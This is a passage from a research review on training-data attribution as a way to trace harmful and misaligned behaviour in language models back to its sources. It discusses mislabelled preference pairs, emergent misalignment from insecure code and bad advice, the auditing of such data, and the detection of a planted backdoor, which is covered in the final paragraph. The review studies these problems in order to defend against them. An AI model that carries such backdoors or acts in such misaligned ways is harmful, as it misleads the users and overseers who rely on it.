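In many of the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggested that swapped labels were a cause of the harmful behaviour. When Goodfire swapped the labels on those 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them, harmful responses fell by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. Removing every pair that included a response from any of four of the 20 contributing language models reduced harmful responses by 84%. This method is blunter, since it would remove about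 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had written equal shares, compared with 8% for the filter.

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model generates its own training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) points out that attribution methods normally assume a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning each experience changes the model and therefore the data it produces next. The paper attributes the change made in a single round of training to the records from that round. This keeps the problem manageable but omits any effect a record has through data generated later. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, aim to capture the longer-term effect by estimating how removing a training example would change the final reward. That estimate still falls short of explaining a particular harmful answer.

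### Which layers these tests covered

None of these experiments tests gradients from the output head alone. Reddy and colleagues came closest, using gradients from only the last four transformer blocks. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code, and scored each by its average similarity to harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure code. The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

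Upper layers can therefore carry some of the connection between insecure code and unrelated harm. Reddy and colleagues report no comparison with all the layers on the misalignment data, so it is unclear how much the lower layers would have added. They also did not remove the high-scoring code and retrain the model to test whether that code caused the harm. The AUC only measures how well the scores separate two kinds of code.

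Concept Influence leaves out the later layers of the network. Kowal and colleagues measured the concept at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama. Weights above that layer can't affect its activations, so they have zero gradient and add nothing to the score. The method still did better than an influence function that included attention weights from every layer. The two methods also used different queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layers, but it does show that a useful score for this behaviour can be computed without the last layer.

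### What an auditor would need

Most of these experiments test whether removing the highest-ranked examples improves the retrained model. Developers need to know this to filter data, and for that purpose a modest average benefit over random removal may be enough.

To find the cause of a behaviour, an auditor needs a set of examples whose removal makes the behaviour largely disappear, preferably a set small enough for a person to read and understand. The mislabelled preference pairs in Goodfire's study come closest to this. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions a practical case in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information from fictional stories about misaligned AI. The bad-advice datasets contain no such small set, because almost any few hundred of their examples are enough to produce the behaviour.

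Showing that a dataset did not cause the misalignment is even harder. Some examples will rank lowest even if all the data are harmful, and the models that Paulo and colleagues trained on the lowest-ranked bad advice still became misaligned. In their mixture of good and bad advice, training on the bottom 20% produced no misalignment, but almost all of that group was good advice. A low score relative to other examples is therefore not evidence of safety. An auditor would have to remove the whole dataset and retrain, or train on it alone, and also consider whether the remaining data could produce the same behaviour.

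The choice of method also leaves room for manipulation. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, influence function and Concept Influence scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company could try several methods and report the one that clears its data. Fixing the method and the removal test before anyone sees the scores would make this harder.

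All the main experiments also started from a behaviour the researchers already knew about. Paulo and colleagues built their queries from the same questions they used to measure misalignment. The ranking didn't depend much on the exact questions, since half of them worked as well as all 44. But someone still had to know that the model gave harmful advice.

Two early studies tried to do without that knowledge. Goodfire grouped prompts and preference pairs by the similarity of their activation differences, and one group revealed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire does not claim that this would have uncovered the specific weakness with formatting instructions. Kowal and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 33 million parameters and looked for internal features that appeared only after the backdoor training. Using those features as queries,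 they found the backdoored examples with an average precision of up to 0.95, where a random ranking would score 0.5. Their method works without knowing the trigger but requires a copy of the model from before the backdoor training.
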